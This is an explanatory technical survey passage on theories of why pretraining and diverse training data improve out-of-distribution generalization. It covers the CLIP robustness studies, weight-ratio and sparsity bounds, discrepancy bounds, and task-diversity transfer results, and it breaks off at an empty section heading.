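# Why pretraining and diverse data improve out-of-distribution generalization: the theoretical accounts

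## What does out-of-distribution generalization mean, and what about pretraining needs explaining?

A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples, and its *generalization* is how well it handles inputs that weren't among them. In practice, these new inputs often come from a different source than the training examples, although textbook theory assumes that the source is the same. For example, a hospital might buy a different scanner, or a photo app might spread to a country that supplied none of its training pictures. Out-of-distribution generalization means doing well in such cases too. *Pretraining*, which means training a model on a large and varied collection of data before training it on the task at hand, often helps. There are several competing theories of why it helps and why it sometimes doesn't.

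### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns English-to-French translation from United Nations documents. A test on more UN documents is *in-distribution* (ID), because the same process produced the training and test text. If the program is instead tested on requests typed in by the public, which have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies, the test is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), even though the task is still translation.

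Let $P$ be the probability distribution that produces the training data, as pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and let $Q$ be the distribution that produces the test data. The ID error of a model $f$ is its average loss under $P$,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The OOD error $R_Q(f)$ is the same average under $Q$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes it as

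$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

Classical theory bounds the difference between a model's error on its training set and $R_P$, but not $\Delta$, the increase in error when the distribution changes.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) uses two small examples that can be combined into one. A classifier has to tell cats from dogs. All its training photos show daytime scenes, with 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors.

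Suppose that after deployment the pattern reverses, so that 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs indoors. The model has seen such photos before, since a tenth of the training cats were outdoors. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and the reversal is an *in-support shift* because it changes only how often familiar inputs occur. If users instead start sending photos taken in the middle of the night, which the training distribution could not have produced, that is an *out-of-support shift*. Real datasets usually mix the two. In a test set of sketches, for example, a few may pass for photographs.

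More daytime photos alone cannot guarantee that a classifier will work on night photos. Zhao gives a short proof. In the cat-and-dog case, suppose two worlds are identical by day, but at night the correct labels are the usual ones in one world and swapped in the other. Both worlds yield the same training set and therefore the same classifier. Its answer for any night photo is wrong in one of the two worlds, so its night-time error is at least 50% in at least one of them. Ruling out the swapped world, absurd as it is, takes an assumption beyond the daytime photos, which is why Arjovsky calls the OOD problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Pretraining might be one way to supply such assumptions.

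### Core and spurious features

The reversal causes trouble for a different reason, which has to do with how models train. The standard method is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM): choose the model with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The animal's shape is a *core feature*, a property that determines the label wherever people use the classifier. The setting is a *spurious feature*, one that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. The rule "indoors means cat" is right on 90% of the training photos but only 10% of the photos after the reversal.

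Shape is the better guide, but whether ERM settles on it depends on how accurately the network can identify it. Suppose that, at some stage of training, the network identifies shape correctly in only 85% of photos, that cats and dogs are equally common, and that errors in the two cues are independent. When the cues disagree, the setting is more likely to be right, because its overall odds of being right are 9 to 1, against 17 to 3 for shape. The best rule based on these two cues therefore follows the setting on every photo, and after the reversal it is wrong nine times out of ten. If the network could identify shape correctly 95% of the time, the best rule would follow shape and the reversal would do no harm.

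Variety in the training data can also reveal that a cue is spurious. Zhao describes a toy model in which the spurious feature agrees with the label with a probability $p_e$ that depends on the environment $e$, such as the place or period the data come from. If $p_e$ is the same in every training environment, the data give no sign that the cue is unreliable. Adding a second batch of photos with most of its cats outdoors would show that it is.

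### What pretraining changes

A neural network for classification has two parts. The *feature extractor* $\phi$ consists of the layers that turn an input into a vector of numbers, called its features. The *head* is the last, linear layer, which turns the features into a prediction. For two classes, it computes a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x)$, whose sign determines whether the prediction is "cat" or "dog". A model trained from scratch starts with random values in both parts, while a pretrained model starts with a feature extractor that has already been trained on something else.

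There are two common ways to adapt such a model to the cat-and-dog task. *Linear probing* trains only the head and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. *Fine-tuning* continues training all the layers. Both use the same labelled daytime photos, with the same lopsided settings, as training from scratch, but they start from a pretrained network. A pretraining collection from the web will contain night scenes, outdoor cats and drawings of dogs, so a network trained on it may learn features that hardly change with the lighting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason pretraining could help with night photos.

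### Measuring robustness

To find out whether pretraining makes models more robust, one cannot simply compare OOD accuracies. Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, and for many shifts the relation is so regular that the models lie close to a straight line once both accuracies are suitably rescaled. Rohan Taori and colleagues therefore introduced *effective robustness* in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). One fits a curve $\beta$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy among models trained from scratch, and then takes the excess over the prediction:

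$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).$$

The usual ID test is ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. ImageNetV2 is a later reproduction of its test set, with small differences in how crowd workers selected the images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. For example, one model trained from scratch might score 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, and another might score 80% and 68%. The second model's OOD accuracy is five points higher, but the trend predicts this from its higher ImageNet accuracy, so its effective robustness is zero. A pretrained model that scores 75% and 69% is six points above the trend, so its effective robustness is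 six points.

Correcting for in-distribution accuracy can change how a result is interpreted. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from a language model raised a vision network's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, from 10.6% to 15.0%. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary classification benchmark, also rose, from 58.7% to 65.6%, so the gain on ImageNet-R may be no larger than the network's higher in-distribution accuracy would predict.

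Among the accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main ones above the line were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set contains. Some other models trained on extra data were not above the line.

### The case of CLIP

The clearest outlier was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. Its *contrastive* loss pulls the features of an image towards those of its own caption and pushes them away from those of other captions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on the task itself. Its accuracy dropped by only 6 points on ImageNetV2, and it stayed accurate on sketches, renditions and objects seen from odd angles.

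CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness to distribution shift: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

Earlier work had already examined the effect of dataset size. Training on a random subset of the same dataset lowers accuracy, but the model stays on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

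To test whether language in training improves robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. The CLIP model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2. These scores fall between those of classifiers trained on 30% of the images (29.3% and 23.1%) and 40% of the images (33.8% and 27.6%), so training with the text added no robustness. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy, but the model still followed the same trend between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy as the classifiers.

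Fang and colleagues also removed nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that teaches the network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

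Changing the prompts improved robustness no more than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses did. Contrastive methods applied to ImageNet images also gave little or no effective robustness. The remaining candidate explanation was the training distribution. On this view, language helped indirectly, because captions spare people from having to assign consistent class labels and so make it practical to train on far more varied images.

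### What has changed since 2022

Fang and colleagues swapped one whole dataset for another, so they could not tell which property of the varied data was responsible for the effect. Much of the later work is about that question, and some is about whether the effect was as large as it looked.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object to using ImageNet accuracy as the only measure of ID accuracy. ImageNet is in-distribution for a model trained on it but not for a model trained on web images, so the ImageNet score understates the web-trained model's ID accuracy. When they predicted OOD accuracy from two ID tests, one for each training distribution, the average advantage over the trend fell from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions.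 For YFCC models it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The models' accuracy on sketches is the same under either comparison and still needs explaining.

Much of CLIP's robustness to drawings came from training on drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) removed from LAION, a dataset of web images, every image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet image does. CLIP's accuracy fell only slightly, so near-copies of the test images are not the main explanation. But millions of other drawings and paintings remained in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed those and trained CLIP on 57 million natural photos. On cleaned test sets of renditions, this model scored 17.8%, against 39.6% for one trained on a random LAION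 sample of the same size. It did slightly better than that model on natural photos.

Diverse training data can also improve accuracy on a style of image that the data doesn't include. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) controlled which styles of image went into training. With almost only natural photos, accuracy on sketches was 19.5%. Adding clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%, and including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. Variety alone therefore closed somewhat less than half the gap between training on photos and training that included those sketches. It did not help on Quickdraw, a set of very rough doodles.

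Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blur and noise, once standard OOD tests, are common in web data. They built six artificial distortions that web images should rarely contain, and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on them. That performance is hard to explain by familiarity with the test images.

The finding on language has held up fairly well. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, on the same 10 million images. The two models had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, and on ImageNetV2 CLIP scored 53.0% and DINO 53.5%. Other comparisons on matched data have mixed results. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) finds accurate vision-language models less robust than ordinary classifiers, while Kempf and colleagues find CLIP somewhat more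 robust. Neither result undermines the main point about data.

Broad data help partly because they include the kind of input that appears in the test, and partly for some other reason. Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that pretraining helps on some distribution shifts and not on others. The proposed explanations answer different questions, and several of them can be true together.

In the coverage account, error stays low when the training data give enough weight to the inputs that occur in the test. Other accounts concern what a network learns from the data. According to the task-diversity account, features that work for many varied training tasks must also work for new ones. In the rich-feature account, broad training yields more of the useful features, so core features are available when a spurious one fails. A more specific proposal for contrastive pretraining is that chains of similar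 images connect domains that look quite different, such as photos and sketches. According to the feature-distortion account, fine-tuning all layers on narrow data can spoil good pretrained features for inputs that the narrow data leave out.

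## When does covering the test inputs in training guarantee low error?

A model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still be wrong about a whole kind of input if that kind was rare in training. If that kind is common at test time, the model's error will be much higher than it was in training. According to the coverage account, a model with very few training errors cannot make many test errors if every kind of input that is common in the test data also made up a reasonable share of the training data.

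### The weight ratio

Let $P$ and $Q$ again be the training and test distributions, and let $E$ be any set of inputs, such as all outdoor cats. The *weight ratio* is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability over all sets that are not too rare at test time:

$$r(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge\epsilon}\ \frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

It lies between 0 and 1. Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner defined it in *Domain adaptation* (2012), where they asked whether a larger sample from one distribution can replace a sample from another.

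In the cat-and-dog reversal, outdoor cats and indoor dogs together make up 10% of the training photos and 90% of the test photos, so the weight ratio is 1/9 and the error can grow at most ninefold. The rule "indoors means cat" reaches that limit, because its error rises from 10% on the training photos to 90% on the test photos.

Suppose that night photos are 1% of the training data and 50% of the test data, and that nothing else changes. The weight ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If a model gets 0.1% of the training photos wrong and all its errors are on night photos, it gets 10% of the night photos wrong. Half the test photos are night photos, so its test error is 5%, which is the worst case. With no night photos in training, the weight ratio is 0 and the model could get every night photo wrong. This agrees with Zhao's argument about two worlds that differ only at night.

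Because of the threshold $\epsilon$, the guarantee can still hold when training misses a few rare test inputs. For example, suppose night photos are missing from training but make up 2% of the test data. Any set with a test probability of 5% must then contain some daytime photos, and the weight ratio at $\epsilon = 0.05$ is about 0.61.

### The theorem and its proof

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the weight ratio to extend a theorem that Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 for in-distribution data. Suppose a class of rules contains the true rule, and training returns some rule from the class that labels all $m$ training examples correctly. Let $d$ be the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If

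$$m \ \ge\ \frac{C\,d}{\epsilon\,r(\epsilon)}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon\,r(\epsilon)}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule in the class that fits the sample has a test error of at most $\epsilon$. Setting $r(\epsilon)=1$ gives back the 1989 theorem.

For the proof, suppose a rule has a test error of at least $\epsilon$. The inputs it gets wrong then have total test probability at least $\epsilon$. By the definition of the weight ratio, their total training probability, which is the rule's training error, is at least $\epsilon\,r(\epsilon)$. By the 1989 theorem, with $\epsilon\,r(\epsilon)$ in place of $\epsilon$, a sample of this size will probably contain, for every such rule, an example that the rule gets wrong.

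The required sample size thus grows by a factor of about one over the weight ratio. A ratio of 0.02 requires 50 times as many examples, or about 83 times as many when the logarithm is included and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. More data can make up for thin coverage unless the ratio is 0.

The guarantee depends roughly on the product of $r$ and $m$, which in the example is proportional to the number of night photos. Doubling the training set by adding sketches would halve the share of night photos but leave their number unchanged, so the guarantee would stay about the same. Coverage in this sense cannot explain why clipart and paintings improved accuracy on sketches in Kempf and colleagues' experiments, because the training data contained no sketches.

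A similar trade-off holds when whole tasks, and not single inputs, change in frequency. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, that has to pick up a regression task from a few examples in its input. The part of their error bound that depends on the shift is proportional to

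$$\sqrt{\{\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\}\;\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of pretraining tasks, $\mu$ that of test tasks, and $\mathcal{E}$ the transformer's excess error on pretraining tasks over the best possible predictor. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much more common some tasks are at test time. For a kind of task that makes up 1% of pretraining and 50% of the test, the bracket is about 25, and the shift multiplies the whole term by about five. A larger transformer and more pretraining data can make $\mathcal{E}$, and with it this term, as small as one likes. But the divergence is infinite if the test includes tasks that pretraining could not have produced.

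### Matching only the features that the rules use

Aaronson and colleagues concede that a weight ratio of 0 is common in practice, so they look for a weaker condition. They describe each input by $n$ features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, where a feature is any measured property of the input, such as the colour of one pixel or a person's age. A rule is $k$-*sparse* if it depends on at most $k$ features.

Let $A$ be the set of features that either the true rule or the learned rule uses, which contains at most $2k$ features. Suppose the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution in training and at test time. Then

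$$m \ \ge\ C\,\frac{d_k + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

examples are enough for every $k$-sparse rule that fits the sample to have a test error of at most $\epsilon$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d_k$ is the VC dimension of the allowed rules on $k$ given features. All other features may change in any way whatever. The reason is simple: neither rule depends on the other features, so how often the two rules disagree depends only on the distribution of $A$.

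The term $k\log n$ comes from not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. With $k=10$, it is about 69 for a thousand features and 138 for a million. If the two distributions merely overlap on $A$, one computes the weight ratio on $A$ alone, and the required sample grows by a factor of about one over that ratio.

The guarantee can therefore hold in full for night photos even if training contained none, provided that the true rule and the learned rule both depend only on ear shape and each ear shape is as common at night as by day. However, the frequencies must match jointly, meaning that each combination of the relevant properties must be as common in testing as in training. In the cat-and-dog reversal, half the animals are cats and half the photos are indoors both before and after, but the combinations change in frequency, so a rule based on the setting fails.

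A model that fits the training data can fail on the test even when the features used by the true rule have the same distribution in both. Suppose the correct label is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. The rule $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, fits the training data perfectly. If $x_2$ is 1 in every test example, this rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of $x_1$ hasn't changed. In the paper's image example, every training photo of a cat or dog has a red top-left pixel, and the test photos have a yellow one. A network could classify every training photo correctly and still swap its answers when the pixel is yellow.

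The theorem gives no guarantee for such a network, because $A$ then includes the pixel and the pixel isn't covered. So two rules that fit the same sample can have guarantees for different test distributions, and we need to know which features the learned rule uses to know under which shifts its error will stay low.

### Grue and the choice of features

A preference for sparse rules would exclude the pixel rule if a rule that uses one feature is available. Aaronson and colleagues connect this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. A thing is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally.

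Their model has two features, the time and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green, sapphires are blue" uses only the kind of stone, while the grue rule also uses the time. With $k=1$, the grue rule is not in the class, and the first rule generalizes to later dates as long as the mix of stones stays the same.

Goodman replied to arguments from simplicity that "green" would be the complicated word for people whose basic words were "grue" and its opposite "bleen", because they would need a date to define it. The same objection applies to the model. If the feature "emerald or sapphire" is replaced with one that flips its value on the chosen date, the grue rule becomes 1-sparse while the green rule needs two features. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the features it starts from. Aaronson and colleagues explicitly assume that the world comes divided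 into distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

Choosing the features is even harder for neural networks, because the first layer typically mixes all the inputs together. For example, a rule that compares the brightness of the left and right halves of a photo depends only on one number, the difference in brightness, but it isn't sparse in the pixels because it uses all of them.

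Aaronson and colleagues handle such cases with *subspace juntas*, rules of the form $f(x)=g(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ reduces the $n$ inputs to $k$ weighted sums. $A$ is now the space spanned by the rows of the learned rule's $W$ and the true rule's $W$ together, and the training and test distributions have to match, or overlap, only after projection onto $A$. In the example, adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't change anything the rule depends on. The result also no longer depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

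The VC dimension is larger when the directions can be chosen freely than in the sparse case, and for some choices of $g$ it is infinite. If $g$ alternates between 0 and 1 along a line, varying the direction is enough to produce any labelling of arbitrarily many points. For rules built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which include ordinary networks with piecewise-linear units, the paper proves a finite bound with a term $kn$ in place of the sparse case's $k\log n$. Some linear dependence on $n$ is unavoidable. With ten directions and a million pixels, $kn$ is ten million, so the usual objection to VC bounds, that modern networks have far too many parameters for their sample sizes, also applies here.

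### When no rule fits perfectly

Real labels are noisy, and the best available rule usually makes some mistakes. For this case, Aaronson and colleagues prove that the rule with the lowest training error satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon,$$

given a sample that now grows with $1/r^2$. Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error any rule in the class can reach, $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule can reach, and $r$ is the weight ratio on the features used by the learned rule and by the rule that achieves $\lambda$.

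The bound can easily be too weak to be useful. In the earlier example, the network identifies shape correctly in 85% of photos, and the setting gives the right label in 90% of the training photos and 10% of the reversed ones. The setting rule gives $\mathrm{opt}=0.10$, and the shape rule, with 15% error on both distributions, gives $\lambda=0.30$. The two cues disagree on 22% of the training photos and 78% of the test photos, so $r$ is about 0.28. The bound comes to 142%, which every classifier satisfies, while the setting rule's actual error after the reversal is 90%. So even when a shift brings no new inputs, coverage guarantees low error only if some rule in the model's class is nearly perfect on both distributions, or the two distributions are very close.

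### The older discrepancy bounds

Earlier theory added a penalty for the shift where the weight ratio multiplies the error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, first bound the test error by the training error plus twice the largest difference in probability that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any set of inputs, plus a term for differences in labelling. They call this measure of distance "overly strict", since it counts sets on which no rule in the class could go wrong. Their main bound counts only the sets on which two rules in the class disagree:

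$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ R_P(h)+\sup_{h',h''}\Big|\Pr_P[h'\neq h'']-\Pr_Q[h'\neq h'']\Big|+\lambda.$$

One can estimate this penalty from unlabelled samples, roughly by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and seeing how well it does. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that estimating the term $\lambda$ requires test labels, and that if $\lambda$ is large, even identical input distributions don't ensure good transfer.

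In the night-photo example, suppose the class contains the true rule and two rules that disagree on every night photo and on no other photo. The older bound's penalty is then 50% minus 1%, or 49%, which makes its bound on test error 49.1%, compared with 5% from the weight ratio. But the older bound is sometimes tighter. If night photos are missing from training and make up 2% of the test data, it gives 2.1%, while the weight ratio at $\epsilon=0.01$ is 0 and gives no bound.

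In the red and yellow pixel example, the cat-or-dog rule and its pixel-flipping twin agree on every training input and disagree on every test input. The penalty therefore takes its maximum value, and the bound guarantees nothing, whichever rule the network has learned. Aaronson and colleagues argue that conditions of this type are almost never met in the cases people care about. A later refinement, the *disparity discrepancy*, fixes $h'$ at the learned rule and lets only the other rule vary. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes it as tighter, but it doesn't help here because the class still contains the twin.

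The sparsity theorem avoids the problem by comparing the learned rule only with the true rule. But the true rule is unknown, so nobody can compute the set $A$ from data. This makes the newer condition very hard to check, though it is often plausible. The older bounds can be checked but are often useless.

### Do trained models meet the conditions?

Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, and a new camera leaves traces in every image it takes. Coverage between two real sources is therefore close to zero when measured on raw inputs, and whether one source covers the other depends on which features are counted. The theorem assumes a class of sparse rules, which depend on only a few features or directions. It doesn't show that training a network produces such rules.

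Aaronson and colleagues report one experiment on real data. They used US census records for 2024 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, training on California and testing on Texas. Their model was *logistic regression*, a linear classifier, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to exactly zero, and they varied the strength of the penalty. Of the 711 available columns, 287 came from the features that the benchmark uses for predicting income. The accuracies below are averaged over the two classes.

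| Columns with non-zero weight | Accuracy, California (held out) | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond about 100 columns, accuracy in California barely changed while accuracy in Texas fell by 9.5 points. At about the same point, the model began to use columns whose distributions differ more between the two states. That fits the theory, but the number of columns can't explain the whole fall. More than half of it, 5.6 points, came between 672 and 702 columns, when the number had almost stopped rising but the penalty was still weakening. Large weights on a few state-specific columns would explain that part at least as well. The experiment also measured the shift in each column separately, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution. The paper presents the result as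 an association, not as a check of the theorem.

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) give evidence for networks using a different notion of coverage. They trained small GPT-2 models on sequences of three symbols. One random table mapped the first two symbols to a hidden intermediate value, and another mapped that value and the third symbol to the answer. If two opening pairs always led to the same answer when followed by the same third symbol, a learner could treat them as interchangeable. An unseen sequence counts as covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example.

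With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, accuracy outside this coverage stayed at chance, about 2%, however long the models trained. The tables were random, so no learner could have done better there. Within the coverage, the models learned sequences much faster when many training examples supported the relevant swap, and sequences with little support lagged even after very long training. Logical coverage alone wasn't enough for these networks, much as a small weight ratio requires a far larger sample. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea from new inputs to new tasks, with a related condition on the parts that make up a task.

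Pretraining might supply features that satisfy the sparsity theorem's conditions. With a fixed pretrained feature extractor $\phi$, the coordinates of $\phi(x)$ can replace $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in the theorem, and day and night photos may overlap in these coordinates although they don't overlap as pixels. The theorem would then apply to a head with few non-zero weights, provided the same few coordinates determine the label by day and by night. The theorem gives no reason to expect pretraining to produce such coordinates.

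### Coverage of responses

Work on language models uses the word "coverage" for something else. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why pretraining on text makes later training succeed, and their answer concerns the probability that a model gives to good answers. Let $\pi_D(y\mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the pretraining data, and $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ the model's probability. The *coverage profile* is

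$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts. Despite the name, a small value is good, because it is the probability of drawing a response that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare.

In *Best-of-N* sampling, a model makes $N$ attempts at a response and a scoring function picks the best. Suppose a particular correct proof has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.01% in the model, a ratio of 1,000. The model has about a 1% chance of producing it in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when the coverage profile is good and fails when it isn't.

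Their main theorem says that ordinary pretraining, which maximizes the probability of the training text, also improves this profile. For $n$ training examples and a class of models that contains $\pi_D$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\frac{\log M(\alpha)}{n}+\alpha\right\}+\frac{\log M(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $M(\alpha)$ is the number of models one needs to approximate every model in the class to within $\alpha$ in log-probability, $c$ is a constant, and the sign $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. The idea of the proof is that each training response the model makes $N$ times too rare costs it about $\log N$ in log-probability. A model with many such misses would have lost to a better one during training.

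The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the length of the responses. The usual pretraining loss, summed over a whole response, can grow in proportion to length, and a single rare answer missing from the training sample can make it infinite. In the coverage profile, that answer counts only in proportion to how often it occurs. When Chen and colleagues trained transformers to find paths in graphs, the coverage profile sometimes got worse while the models kept getting closer to the data distribution by the usual measure. For large $N$, the profile predicted success better than that measure did.

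These results don't cover unfamiliar inputs, because the theorem assumes that prompts follow the same distribution $\mu$ in pretraining and in later use. The link to a later task also requires that good answers to that task already be reasonably probable under the pretraining data. Chen and colleagues note that a change in the prompts would add a coefficient for the mismatch. The weight ratio can serve as this coefficient. If a certain kind of prompt makes up 1% of pretraining and half of later use, the ratio is 50, so a coverage failure of 0.1% on the old prompts can become 5% on the new ones, as with the night photos.

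## Why do varied pretraining tasks give features that transfer to new tasks?

The task-diversity account offers an explanation for why pretraining would produce useful features, which the coverage theorems don't. A feature extractor that has to serve many different tasks must keep the information that all of them use, so a new task that depends on the same information needs only a new head.

### Shared features and separate heads

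Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. The theorem assumes $t$ pretraining tasks with $n$ labelled examples each, and a new task with $m$ examples. All the tasks share the same input distribution and one true feature extractor $\phi^*$, and differ only in their heads. Pretraining chooses the extractor and the $t$ heads that together give the lowest average loss on all $nt$ examples. The extractor then stays fixed while a new head is trained on the $m$ new examples, as in linear probing.

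For any other extractor $\phi$, let $e_j(\phi)$ be the extra error on task $j$ when $\phi$ replaces $\phi^*$ and the task gets the best possible head for $\phi$. Let $e_{\text{new}}(\phi)$ be the largest such error over all new tasks of interest. The pretraining tasks are *diverse* if, for every $\phi$ in the class,

$$e_{\text{new}}(\phi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\nu}\cdot\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}e_j(\phi)+\varepsilon .$$

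A feature extractor that does well on average across the pretraining tasks can't do very badly on any new task. A larger $\nu$ means the pretraining tasks are more diverse, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error.

Under this condition, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new task's error exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_w}{n}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{C_w}{m}}+\varepsilon$$

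with high probability. $C_\phi$ and $C_w$ measure the complexity of the extractors and the heads, roughly their numbers of free parameters. The term with $C_\phi$ falls as the number of pretraining tasks grows, because every task contributes examples for learning the shared extractor. The middle term falls only with the number of examples per task, since each pretraining task has its own head to learn. Only the term with $m$ depends on the data for the new task.

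The proof first bounds the average pretraining error of the learned extractor. It then uses the diversity condition to convert this into a bound for the new task, and finally adds the error from fitting the new head.

A model trained only on the new task would have to learn the extractor from the $m$ examples too, so its error would be about $\sqrt{(C_\phi+C_w)/m}$. If the features and heads are linear, with 1,000 input variables and two features, an accurate pretrained extractor cuts the number of examples needed for the new task by a factor of about 500.

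### Two features, two pairs of tasks

With linear heads, $\nu$ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the heads' second-moment matrix,

$$M=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}w_jw_j^\top .$$

Suppose there are two features, $z_1$ for an animal's size and $z_2$ for the shape of its ears. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. If one pretraining task uses only size and the other only ear shape, the heads are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and

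$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5. An extractor that drops ear shape has a squared error of 0 on one task and 1 on the other, which averages 0.5, so pretraining penalizes it heavily.

If the heads are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ instead, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.05\\0.05&0.005\end{pmatrix},$$

and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0025. Consider an extractor that outputs the single number $z_1+0.05\,z_2$. With the best heads, its error is about 0.0025 on each task, and noise in the labels can easily hide so small a loss. Now let a new task depend on ear shape alone, with the head $(0,1)$. The best head for this extractor has an error of 0.9975, while always guessing the average gives an error of 1. More labelled examples of the new task won't help as long as the extractor stays fixed.

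If no pretraining task used ear shape, the eigenvalue would be 0, and the data would fit the right extractor and one with a wrong second feature equally well. A new task that used only size would be unaffected. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (Shimizu, 2026) simulates both situations for an economist who uses pretrained features as control variables. The estimates centred near the true value when the new task's head was a weighted sum of the pretraining heads, and were clearly shifted away from it otherwise.

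### How much data a weakly used feature needs

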